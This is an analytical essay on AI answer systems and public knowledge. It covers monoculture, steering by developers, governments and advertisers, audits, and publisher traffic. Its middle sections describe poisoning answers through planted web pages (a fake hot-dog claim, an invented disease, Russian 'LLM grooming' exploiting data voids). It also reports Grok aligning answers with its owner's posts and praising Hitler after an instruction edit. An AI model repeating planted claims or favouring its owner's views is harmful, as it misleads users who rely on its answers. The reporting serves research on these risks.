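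Ozturkcan's argument uses two ideas from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. Testimonial injustice, in Ozturkcan's account, occurs when someone's credibility is unfairly withheld or obscured, as when a summary hides the journalist whose reporting it uses. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people lack the means to make sense of their situation, as when readers can't see where a claim came from. Ozturkcan says these harms arise reliably when three conditions all hold: the answer doesn't prominently show its sources, it replaces those sources in users' attention, and the platform's policies give the sources no share of the benefit and no way to object.

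The three conditions make the argument more precise but also limit its scope. Most AI Overviews and web-based chatbot answers link to their sources, so whether the argument covers them depends on how visible a link has to be. It applies more clearly to answers from memory and to systems that often cite nothing. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found no cited websites in 82% of Grok's responses and 38% of Gemini's. The paper that makes the argument is also conceptual and doesn't measure how often the three conditions occur together.

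"Injustice" doesn't quite fit some of these cases. In Fricker's central examples, prejudice leads a listener to disbelieve a speaker, whereas a summary may present a journalist's claims as true without naming the journalist. That is closer to a failure to give credit. But Ozturkcan is right that an answer can be legal under copyright law and still leave readers unable to judge whose claims they are relying on. Readers who can't identify a source can't hold it to account or ask it for a correction, and the platform that composed the answer may have less expertise in the subject than the source.

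### Wihbey on lock-in

In *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, Wihbey (2024) fears that concentrated authority could become permanent. AI systems learn from records of the past, but democratic life often depends on bringing out knowledge and preferences that people haven't yet expressed. If AI increasingly shapes what the public knows, and later systems learn from the result, public knowledge could become a product of AI. Wihbey calls this "epistemic anachronism" and warns of "epistemic capture or lock-in". The paper's examples are journalism, content moderation and polling.

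Retrieval weakens part of this argument, since a system that reads today's news isn't limited to old training data. But it can't retrieve what nobody has written down. If nobody has asked a town's residents about a planned bypass, a system can only guess their views from what similar people said elsewhere. A council that relied on the guess might never hold a meeting where the residents could have changed their minds.

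The evidence doesn't suggest that lock-in is inevitable. Wright and colleagues found that newer models generally make more varied claims, which is the opposite of what a tightening feedback loop would produce. As a remedy, Wihbey proposes AI models that are modest about what they know and norms that stress that the models' judgements are incomplete. This would help only if users then consulted other sources.

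### Five sources or one

Some simple arithmetic shows what a group loses when its members stop using separate sources. Suppose five people each consult a different source on a yes-or-no question, and each source is right 70% of the time. If the sources make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837.

The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time, although no single source does better than 70%. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, by which the majority of a group of independent, better-than-chance judges becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

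| What the five people consult | Majority right | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent sources, each right 70% of the time | 83.7% | 0.2% |
| One shared source, right 70% of the time | 70% | 30% |
| One shared source, right 95% of the time | 95% | 5% |
| Five independent sources, each right 95% of the time | 99.9% | Almost never |

Over 1,000 questions, the shared source that is right 95% of the time leads the group to 50 wrong answers, while the five weaker sources lead it to 163. But the shared source's mistakes are much harder to find, because everyone in the group gives the same wrong answer and no disagreement suggests a problem. With the five weaker sources, at least one person disagrees with the wrong answer in about 161 of the 163 cases.

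Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) is mostly about hiring, but it gives two good reasons to be cautious about such calculations. First, sources are rarely independent, because people share biases and newspapers copy one another, so the true figure for five weaker sources would probably be below 83.7%. Second, a single system can combine many judgements. In the paper's simulations, one shared ranking that averaged every firm's estimates selected better candidates than the firms did separately. A synthesis system that fairly weighed five independent sources could similarly give every reader the benefit of all five.

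That is the best case for synthesis, but it depends on the system weighing its sources well and telling readers when those sources disagree. The systems that counted small migraine trials or left out one side of a debate would do neither.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared source discourages exploration. In another simulation, 1,000 people in turn chose between two options, each picking the one with the better record so far. Society failed to identify the better option more often when everyone saw the same record than when separate groups kept their own. People who share a record may all abandon a good option that does badly at first by chance, while a group with a separate record may still give it a fair trial. A little-known treatment or an unfashionable explanation could be neglected in the same way if every answer left it out. A few people ignoring the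 advice can be enough to prevent this, and platforms also run their own experiments.

### Decisions that rest on independent judgement

When we rely on juries, grant panels and medical second opinions, we assume that people who agree have reached their conclusions at least partly independently. If every member of a panel has read the same AI answer, their agreement may provide little more evidence than the answer alone.

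Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, suggest that this could happen across a whole society, and call the result a "monoculture of advice". They focus on cases where people act on an AI system's recommendation with little checking or comparison. Whether a monoculture develops depends on how many providers there are, how similar their outputs are, how much the systems personalise answers, how differently people phrase their questions, how readily people accept the advice, and how closely they follow it.

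The first of these conditions is largely met, since a few companies provide most of the answers. The evidence on whether those answers are similar is mixed, and people word their questions differently, which tends to make the answers less alike. People do take up the answers, but the experiments on belief found average shifts of only about a tenth of the scale. The effect on what people do is the least certain, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that most studies measure intentions or self-reported use instead of actual behaviour.

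Spiro looked for signs of a monoculture among users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what AI models would later predict, but Spiro found no reliable AI effect after accounting for the crowd's movement towards the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. The later forecasts also came from early 2023, when few people could have made a habit of consulting ChatGPT, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled.

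A panel can keep its independence and still use AI if its members write down their own conclusions first. Suppose the five people with weaker sources vote before they see the answer from the system that is right 95% of the time. Suppose also that the system's mistakes are independent of theirs. Over 1,000 questions, the majority's answer matches the system's on about 803, and only 8 of those shared answers are wrong. The answers differ on about 197 questions, which include the other 42 of the system's 50 mistakes. The panel should still usually accept the system's answer when they differ, but it now knows which fifth of the questions to investigate. If the members had read the system's answers before voting, they might have agreed with all 1,000.

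## Who can deliberately steer the answers

When a few systems answer most people's questions, influencing even one of them is worth a lot of money or effort. Developers and their owners can influence a system's answers by choosing its training text, its hidden instructions and the sites it may use. Governments can regulate what models write or refuse to buy models they dislike. Advertisers can pay for space in or beside the answers, and anyone else can publish pages and hope the systems retrieve them.

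### Developers and owners

The quickest way to change a system's answers is to edit its hidden instructions. The best-known cases involve Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025 users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok's replies to unrelated questions began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk had often posted about. Both times xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised edit and reversed it. After the second incident, xAI started publishing Grok's instructions.

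These cases show that one person with access can redirect the answers every user gets, but they don't show that Musk ordered either change. But Musk has been open about wanting Grok to give different answers. In June 2025, when Grok wrote that right-wing political violence had been more frequent than left-wing violence in recent years, Musk called this false and said the company was working on it. In early July, xAI added an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI deleted the instruction.

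The evidence about Grokipedia is less direct. Musk has complained about Wikipedia, and Grokipedia uses a different mix of sources from Wikipedia's, but neither fact shows that he chose the wording of any article.

Steering can also be open and reasonable. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the developers of a European language model excluded websites sanctioned under EU law from its training text, including a large network of pro-Russian sites. Because the developers disclosed this exclusion, readers can disagree with it.

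Choices made during training are usually harder to see. He, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* that AI development contains "mechanisms of hidden influence" that social dynamics can amplify. For example, many developers pay people to rate a model's answers and then train it to produce the kind the raters prefer. If the raters' guidelines favoured one view of tax policy, the model could learn that view without any written instruction for users to discover. Marchal and colleagues imagine a more deliberate version, in which someone gives an AI agent a worldview and leaves it to spread that view through thousands of personalised conversations.

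### Governments

China regulates what models write. Its 2023 rules for public generative AI services require content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. A 2024 technical standard sets tests for compliance. Developers need a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. They need another 500 that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those, so a developer can't comply by making the model refuse everything.

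The effects of steering are easy to demonstrate. The Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot declined to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Because DeepSeek had published the model's parameters, the American company Perplexity could retrain it to answer such questions. The cause of a particular slanted answer is harder to establish, because a model trained on an already censored web could repeat the official view without being instructed to.

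The US government has used its buying power to influence how models answer. An executive order of July 2025, titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models shouldn't favour. It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into these models unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

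A government that decides which ideas count as ideology is steering the answers, though one can defend the order as a customer's request for an unbiased product. The order cites a real failure, in which an image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures. It doesn't cover what companies sell to the public. It could still affect those products, because maintaining one model is cheaper than maintaining two, but the order itself is not evidence that it has.

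### Advertisers

In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for US users on its free and cheapest paid plans. It labels them and places them apart from the answer. OpenAI says, as Google does of its overviews, that the answer can affect which advertisement appears but that advertisers can't influence the answer. Critics fear that this will change, but the public evidence doesn't show that a payment has altered the wording of an answer.

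A company is more likely to bias its answers by optimising them for revenue than by making a corrupt deal with an advertiser. Suppose it tests two ways of answering questions about old gas boilers. One suggests a repair, and the other suggests comparing new heat pumps, which leads to more clicks on advertisements. If the company keeps whichever version earns more, its answers will increasingly favour purchases, even though no advertiser asked for this.

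### Pages written for AI systems

Businesses can also try to get mentioned in answers without paying the company that runs the system. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, after the older practice of designing pages to rank well in search. Some of it helps everyone, such as a clinic stating its opening hours clearly, but some of it is deceptive. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter Thomas Germain describes finding AI answers about a medical product that relied on a fake study a company had put online. He also mentions a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to "best product" questions cited a company's own page that ranked the company first.

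In early 2026, Germain published a joke page on a personal website, claiming to be the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI systems were repeating the claim within a day, although Anthropic's Claude did not.

The subject made this unusually easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for it, so nothing contradicted the page. A Business Insider reporter published a rival claim to the title, but it didn't work. Germain suspects this was because other pages had repeated the original claim by then, including a BBC article explaining that it was false. The demonstration shows that a single page can supply the answer when no other page covers the question, but not that it can change the answer to a well-covered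 one.

In May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies cover AI answers, but it added no new rules (PPC Land, 2026). Under these policies, sites that try to manipulate AI responses may rank lower or disappear from search results. This penalty deters businesses that depend on search traffic more than it deters someone with a disposable website.

### An invented disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania, supposedly linked to blue light from screens. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The preprints included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one contained the sentence "This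 entire paper is made up". By April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was explaining what caused it.

In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described only the symptoms, chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania, the made-up disease, only after she had ruled those out. She had wanted to show students how web pages end up in training text, but the early answers came so soon after the pages about bixonimania went up that the chatbots may well have found the pages by searching the web.

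The claim then entered the medical literature. That November, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of dark circles under the eyes. The description was one sentence, with a citation, in a study of 250 real patients. The journal later retracted the paper, and Futurism quotes a notice that mentions a reference to a "fictitious" disease. Osmanovic Thunström told SEE Check that the paper's authors had probably got the reference from an AI system and hadn't read it. That is a guess, but they can't have read the preprint carefully. Their paper also gave chatbots a peer-reviewed source for the disease. As late as March 2026, ChatGPT gave *Nature* the answer that bixonimania was probably made up, and a few days later the answer that it was real.

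### How much Russian propaganda gets through

The Pravda network is a group of roughly 150 to 190 websites that published about 3.6 million pro-Russian articles in 2024. It mostly republishes material from state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed aimed more at chatbots than at readers, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

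There is good evidence that Russian organisations intend to steer models' answers. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) judges that the Pravda network is "almost certainly intended" to shape models' responses, and found its articles in Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use for training. Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, cite leaked documents in which a separate Russian organisation planned tens of thousands of cloned websites, partly to influence language models. But this evidence doesn't prove that the efforts succeeded, and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* notes that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

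Estimates of the effect vary widely. The news-rating company NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots with 13 prompts the following month and found a much lower rate. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), two Princeton researchers tried to settle the question with a far larger sample. On the other side of the debate, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the non-profit Global Disinformation Index (GDI), tested subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) describes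 a test by the British think tank Demos that used claims from one sanctioned Russian outlet.

| Study | Sample | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Ten chatbots, false claims spread by the network | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Four chatbots, 416 answers | 5% |
| Demos, in InternetUA | Five models, 3,000 answers | About 17% |
| Hovhannisyan and colleagues | Four chatbots, neutral questions about Armenia | 7.2% |
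| Greene and Shapiro | Five models, nearly 90,000 answers | Under 10% |
| GDI | Two models, 128 answers each, little-covered subjects | About 70% |

GDI's figure includes answers that repeated a claim but attributed it to a source or questioned it. Claude presented a claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral's model did so in about 34%. For example, Mistral's model wrote that Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says never happened. When asked the same question eight times, the model gave answers ranging from an unqualified yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

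The studies report different rates but disagree less than they appear to. Greene and Shapiro found even lower rates for ordinary questions about Ukraine than for questions based on propaganda. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, nearly all 34 answers that cited the Pravda network came from very specific prompts about claims that reputable media hadn't covered. In the Armenian study, 11 of the 12 wrong answers to neutral questions were about one story, that famous artists had criticised the prime minister. Users asking typical questions about the war will therefore rarely get Kremlin propaganda, but they may well get it if they ask about an obscure claim.

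*LLMs grooming or data voids?* concludes that data voids explain the problem better than manipulation does, but the two explanations overlap. Someone who invents a story, such as the capture of a village, creates a data void as well as the material that fills it, because no reputable outlet reports an event that didn't happen. The paper acknowledges that some voids may be artificial.

Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the false claim didn't fall measurably. One possible reason is that other websites had already copied the claims. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

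### Bias that nobody chose

A slanted answer doesn't prove that someone deliberately slanted it. Models lean towards English Wikipedia, probably because so much of their training text is in English, and developers have no obvious reason to want their models to overgeneralise medical findings.

Some cases fall between deliberate steering and accident. In July 2025, users noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a controversial subject. xAI said that nobody had instructed the model to do this, and that it was matching its answers to the views of the company it identified as its maker. If this is right, the owner influenced the answers without giving an order. Once a company learns of a bias, it is responsible for choosing to leave it in place.

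Deliberate and accidental errors can combine in one answer. The Armenian story began with videos of foreign rock stars that someone had deliberately doctored. Chatbots later repeated the story by mistake. Gemini then named two more artists as critics of the prime minister, although Hovhannisyan and colleagues could find no such criticism from either.

### Whether outsiders can catch it

Steering a synthesised answer is probably harder to notice than steering a ranked list. Someone who opened Germain's page from a list of links would see whose website it was and might suspect a joke, but a synthesised answer can remove that clue. It can also omit a fact or soften an adjective without any visible sign of the change, whereas a demoted page still appears further down the list. Citations can be incomplete too. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced links,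 so the researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources Claude had used.

Outsiders can question these systems as often as they like, and they have found many problems. Users exposed Grok's instructions, and journalists documented DeepSeek's refusals. Gizmodo reports that Google removed some AI Overviews on liver-related searches in January 2026 after a *Guardian* investigation. Ranked search results were never transparent either, since Google keeps its ranking formula secret.

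Crude steering is the easiest kind for outsiders to detect. Suppose a chatbot recommends a certain brand in 50% of relevant answers, and a hidden change raises this to 70%. An auditor would need about 90 answers from before the change and 90 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. If the change raised the rate only to 53%, the auditor would need about 4,300 of each. Over ten million relevant answers, that smaller change would still produce 300,000 extra recommendations. The auditor must also have collected the earlier answers before knowing there was anything to look for.

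Auditors face other obstacles in detecting deliberate steering. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that identical searches can give different answers seconds apart, so a single odd answer proves little. Answers tailored to a user's history may never appear in an auditor's test account. Google's spam policy also forbids automated queries without permission, which appears to cover many large independent audits as well as commercial scraping. Even if an auditor establishes that answers have shifted, the answers alone don't show whether somebody ordered the change, an outsider planted something or a routine update caused it. Finding the cause usually requires the company's internal records or a leak.

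## What happens to the supply of knowledge

Even a synthesis system that nobody has slanted depends on what people have found out and published. An answer about cooked rice may draw on laboratory tests of bacteria, a reporter's account of a food-poisoning outbreak and a forum thread by people who cook for large families. Openly available research, reporting, reference works and discussion make up the knowledge commons, which needs constant additions because laws, prices and medical advice change.

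People and institutions add to the supply of knowledge for different reasons. Commercial publishers need visits, which bring in advertising money and subscribers. Volunteers on Wikipedia and in forums work for recognition or because they enjoy it, and have usually been readers first. Universities and government agencies pay their staff whether or not anyone visits their websites. If synthesis systems reduce visits, they will therefore harm newspapers and volunteer projects much more than a national statistics office.

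### Two weeks without AI Overviews

The best evidence on visits comes from Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the US, paid them to keep a Chrome extension installed for two weeks, and randomly assigned them to three groups. Google worked as usual for 396 of them. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched.

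The table compares the first two groups. It counts clicks on unpaid links to other websites, including links inside the overviews.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search where Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of those searches with no click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search where Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Clicks per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

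When Google produced an overview, showing it to users reduced clicks by 38% and increased zero-click searches, in which the user opens no result, by 33%. In a revised version of the paper, Agarwal and Sen put these figures at 39.8% and 34.5%. As a check on the method, the third row of the table covers pages without an overview, where the extension changed nothing and clicks were nearly the same in both groups. Showing overviews didn't measurably change clicks on advertisements, so Google apparently lost no advertising clicks while other websites lost visits.

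A website's loss depends on how often its readers' searches produce an overview. Suppose half of a site's visits come from Google. If overviews appear on about 42% of searches, as they did in the experiment, the site loses roughly 9% of its visits. If its pages mostly answer questions and an overview appears every time, it loses about 20%.

Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them. Overviews lower down made no difference to clicks. But Google chooses where each overview appears, so the searches with lower overviews may have been of a different kind.

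People whose overviews had disappeared were just as satisfied with Google as people who still saw them. Both groups rated their satisfaction and the quality of the information at about 4 out of 5, and rated information equally easy to find. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take visits from publishers without measurably improving the user's experience. The ratings support this, but more than 95% of people in both groups either noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure. A general rating after two weeks could easily miss a few seconds saved on each search. The survey also didn't test whether people had found correct answers.

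The experiment covered only desktop computers, and its participants were paid volunteers who browsed a lot. People searching on phones may behave differently. The results for AI Mode are even less reliable, because many people in that group uninstalled the extension or found ways around it. Those who remained clicked on 0.36 links per search and were much less satisfied than the other groups, but unlike most AI Mode users, they hadn't chosen to use it.

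### Google's reply

An earlier tracking study, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), found a similar pattern in 68,879 searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only about 1% of visits.

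Google objected that the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", as PPC Land reports. The objection has some merit. Pew compared different searches, and people who ask questions that produce a summary might click less anyway. It also repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so its records may not always match what people saw. The experiment doesn't have these problems, and it still found a large drop in clicks. It also confirmed that few people follow the citations, which accounted for about 8% of all clicks.

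Google's fullest defence is Reid's (2025) *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*. Reid wrote that total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the year and that their average quality had risen, but gave no figures for either claim. Stable totals are compatible with the experiment if people are searching more. They are also compatible with large losses for some sites, and Reid acknowledged that visits were moving towards forums, videos and podcasts.

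The claim about quality has less support. According to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, Reid said in 2026 that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, where someone opens a page, grabs a fact and leaves. If so, the extra clicks in the group without overviews should have included many such visits. Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often people went back to the results, how often they left within ten seconds or how long they stayed.

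Google has also said that overviews increase searches by more than 10% for the kinds of query that show them, according to MediaPost. Agarwal and Sen found no change in the number of searches, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of that size. Even if searches did rise by 10%, a 39.8% drop in clicks per search would leave websites with about a third fewer visits from these queries.

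Publishers have raised similar fears before, about services such as Google News that collect headlines from many sites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, cite research that mostly found the opposite. When Google News became unavailable in Spain, for example, Spanish publishers lost visits. But a headline gives people a reason to open the article, whereas an overview often gives them the answer. A publisher also can't recover its visits just by withholding its pages, because an overview based on other sites can satisfy the same readers. (Whether publishers should have legal remedies is a separate question.)

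### Wikipedia, forums and the decline that came first

Wikipedia is one of the sources that overviews cite most, and its detailed public traffic data let researchers separate the effect of overviews from other causes. Google launched overviews in the US in May 2024, but began introducing them in the European Union only in early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan therefore compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions, and did the same with French.

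Average monthly visits from search engines to the English articles were 15.7% lower in the rest of 2024 than in the five months before the launch. Visits to the German versions fell by 10.8%, although few of their readers saw overviews. Relative to the German versions, English visits fell to 0.945 of their earlier level (0.843 / 0.892), so the estimated effect of overviews is a loss of about 5.5%. The French comparison gives a loss of 4.8%.

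By this estimate, about two-thirds of the fall in English visits had causes other than overviews. Part of it was probably seasonal, and chatbots may have caused some of it too. People in Germany could use ChatGPT throughout, so the 5% estimate covers one Google feature, not AI as a whole. It is also an average over readers everywhere, and only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US. If the whole loss was among US readers, their visits fell by about 14%, closer to the overall loss of about a fifth in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. The comparison can't rule out some other event that affected English readers more than German or French ones.

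Wikipedia's broader figures show a longer decline, but they don't isolate its causes.

| Measure | Period | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visits, estimated by Similarweb | 2022 to 2025 | Down 23% | The Signpost (2026) |
| Search visits attributed to AI Overviews | May to December 2024 | Down about 5% | Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan |
| Page views by people | 2025, against the same months of 2024 | Down about 8% | Search Engine Journal |

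The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, calculated the 8% figure after discovering that some apparently human visits in 2025 came from bots designed to avoid detection. It blames AI search and social platforms. An essay in The Signpost, the Wikipedia community's newspaper, argues that the main cause is a generation that scrolls through fragments instead of reading articles, and that AI has only sped up the decline. That is plausible, but the 23% fall covers almost exactly the period in which chatbots spread, so the figure can't show which cause is the main one.

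The foundation doesn't expect the visitors to return on their own. In its draft plan for 2026–27, it calls the decline "a structural shift" (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026). One of its targets is to keep the fall in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December, according to a later guide in The Signpost. Pew Research Center reports that bots made more than 88 billion page views in 2025. Bots take Wikipedia's content but don't become editors or donors.

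Fewer readers could mean fewer people to write and fund Wikipedia, which is the Wikimedia Foundation's main worry in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. The evidence for a fall in contributions is weaker than the evidence for a fall in visits. A study cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that, after ChatGPT's launch, popular new articles that resembled its output lost more readers than other articles did, but found weaker evidence that people edited them less.

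People asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, after ChatGPT appeared. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, the answer stays private, so nobody else can find it later. On Reddit, by contrast, the numbers of comments and commenters rose after exposure to AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that this is because overviews often link to Reddit, which seldom ranks near the top of ordinary search results. A site may therefore gain if overviews make it more prominent.

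Commercial publishers' best-known losses also began before AI Overviews. Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and it cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Overviews may have made the losses worse, but Google had not launched them for most of that period.

### A model of knowledge collapse

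AI could also shrink the knowledge commons even if publishers lost no visits. Suppose a software engineer tracks down a rare bug. The main reward is a working system, but the engineer also learns something general and may post it where others can find it. If an AI system fixes the bug instead, the engineer saves a day but doesn't learn anything to post.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical model. In each period, people make decisions that depend on two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how bonds and shares work, is the same for everyone. Context-specific knowledge concerns one person's situation, such as how much risk they can bear. In the model, context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, and the two together are worth more than general knowledge alone.

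Learning about one's own situation takes effort, and that effort also adds a little to the public stock of general knowledge. Each person's contribution is too small to benefit them noticeably, so they ignore it when deciding how much effort to make. If an AI system gives everyone advice about their own situation, then the better the advice is, the less people gain from their own effort, so they make less of it and add less to the public stock.

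The stock also loses value as the world changes. Its size in the next period is

1 / (1 / (current stock + new contributions) + rate of change).

Suppose the stock is 5, people contribute 5 in each period and the rate of change is 0.1. The next stock is 1 / (1/10 + 0.1) = 5, so contributions exactly replace what goes out of date. If AI advice halves contributions to 2.5, the stock falls to about 4.3 in the next period and does not collapse, but eventually settles at 3.9, a loss of 22%.

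A collapse also requires a feedback loop. When there is less general knowledge, learning about one's own situation is less useful, so people make even less effort and general knowledge shrinks further. Whether it shrinks to zero depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. The critical value is an elasticity of 4, at which a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4%.

When the stock of knowledge is near zero, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to the square of the stock, while the effort people choose is proportional to the stock raised to the power of half the elasticity. With an elasticity of 6, halving the stock cuts the needed effort to a quarter but the chosen effort to an eighth, so the stock keeps falling. With an elasticity of 2, the chosen effort only halves, which is more than needed, so the stock recovers.

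| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of AI advice | Long-run stock of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any level | Above zero, but smaller when the advice is better |
| Above 4 | Below a threshold | High or zero, depending on the starting stock |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | Zero |

People in the model are best off with moderately accurate advice, because beyond some point the damage to general knowledge outweighs the benefit of better advice. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) concludes that regulators could suspend such advice until knowledge recovers and then cap its accuracy. A cap would be hard to justify to someone who got a worse answer because of it. Helping people pool what they learn is a much more attractive remedy, since in the model it always makes them better off and makes collapse less likely.

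The basic model's conclusions depend most on the assumption that only people produce general knowledge. In the model, the AI system can identify exactly which investments suit a person without adding to anyone's understanding of investments. Real advice doesn't divide so neatly into general and personal knowledge. To recommend the right dose of a drug, for example, a chatbot has to draw on both general medical knowledge and facts about the patient.

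Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in two ways. In the first, better AI also helps people pool their knowledge, but the stock still vanishes as the advice becomes extremely accurate unless pooling improves quickly enough. In the second, AI produces some general knowledge itself, so the stock can no longer fall to zero. In the numerical example, an AI contribution of 2.5 would hold the stock at 3.9 even if people stopped contributing, and would restore it to 5 if people still contributed 2.5. More accurate advice still reduces the stock in this version, but only because the AI's contribution stays fixed. If that contribution grew as the advice improved, the stock could rise.

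The result is also weaker where people have other reasons to learn. Doctors have to complete years of training however good the software is, so their effort is less elastic. Scientists and reporters are paid to produce general knowledge, whereas everyone in the model produces it as a by-product. The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate the elasticity for any real group, so it shows that a collapse is possible under certain conditions, not that one is likely.

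The model also applies better to personal advice than to AI Overviews. An overview about storing rice mostly spreads general knowledge, which in the model benefits everyone. The danger from overviews is that they take readers away from the people who publish that knowledge, and the model doesn't include publishers.

### AI-written pages among the sources

The commons can also fill with text that adds no new observations. *Synthetic Sources?* measured how often synthesis systems cite AI-written pages. The researchers put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four systems and collected 26,266 cited pages. They could extract the text of 19,154 of these, which they ran through Pangram, an AI-writing detector. About 16% of the tested pages appeared to be AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

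The true share of AI-written pages is probably higher. Pangram flagged none of 200 texts that people wrote before ChatGPT existed, so it seems to raise few false alarms. But it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists identified as publishing AI-generated news. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, about 23% of the cited pages were AI-written. This is a rough estimate, because some of the 105 articles may have had human authors.

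Filtering out a few bad websites wouldn't solve the problem, because the 25 most cited sites supplied only 2.9% of the AI-written pages and the rest were scattered across more than a thousand others. Readers would also struggle to spot these pages, since none of the 200 that the researchers checked by hand disclosed the use of AI.

AI-written pages can be accurate, and the study didn't check whether these were. A scientist may have used a chatbot to write up a real experiment, and some of the pages were in an official archive of medical research. Pages that merely rewrite other pages are a bigger problem, because models can treat repetition as evidence and any error in the rewriting can pass into the next answer.

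### Knowledge that AI creates

AI also adds to the commons. Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI systems have taught themselves to play Go, found faster ways to multiply matrices and proved theorems, and that they help scientists design proteins. Software can check results in games, algorithms and formal proofs, so a system can produce something new and confirm that it is correct without copying a person. This kind of knowledge doesn't depend on visits to anyone's website, and once somebody publishes it, everyone can use it.

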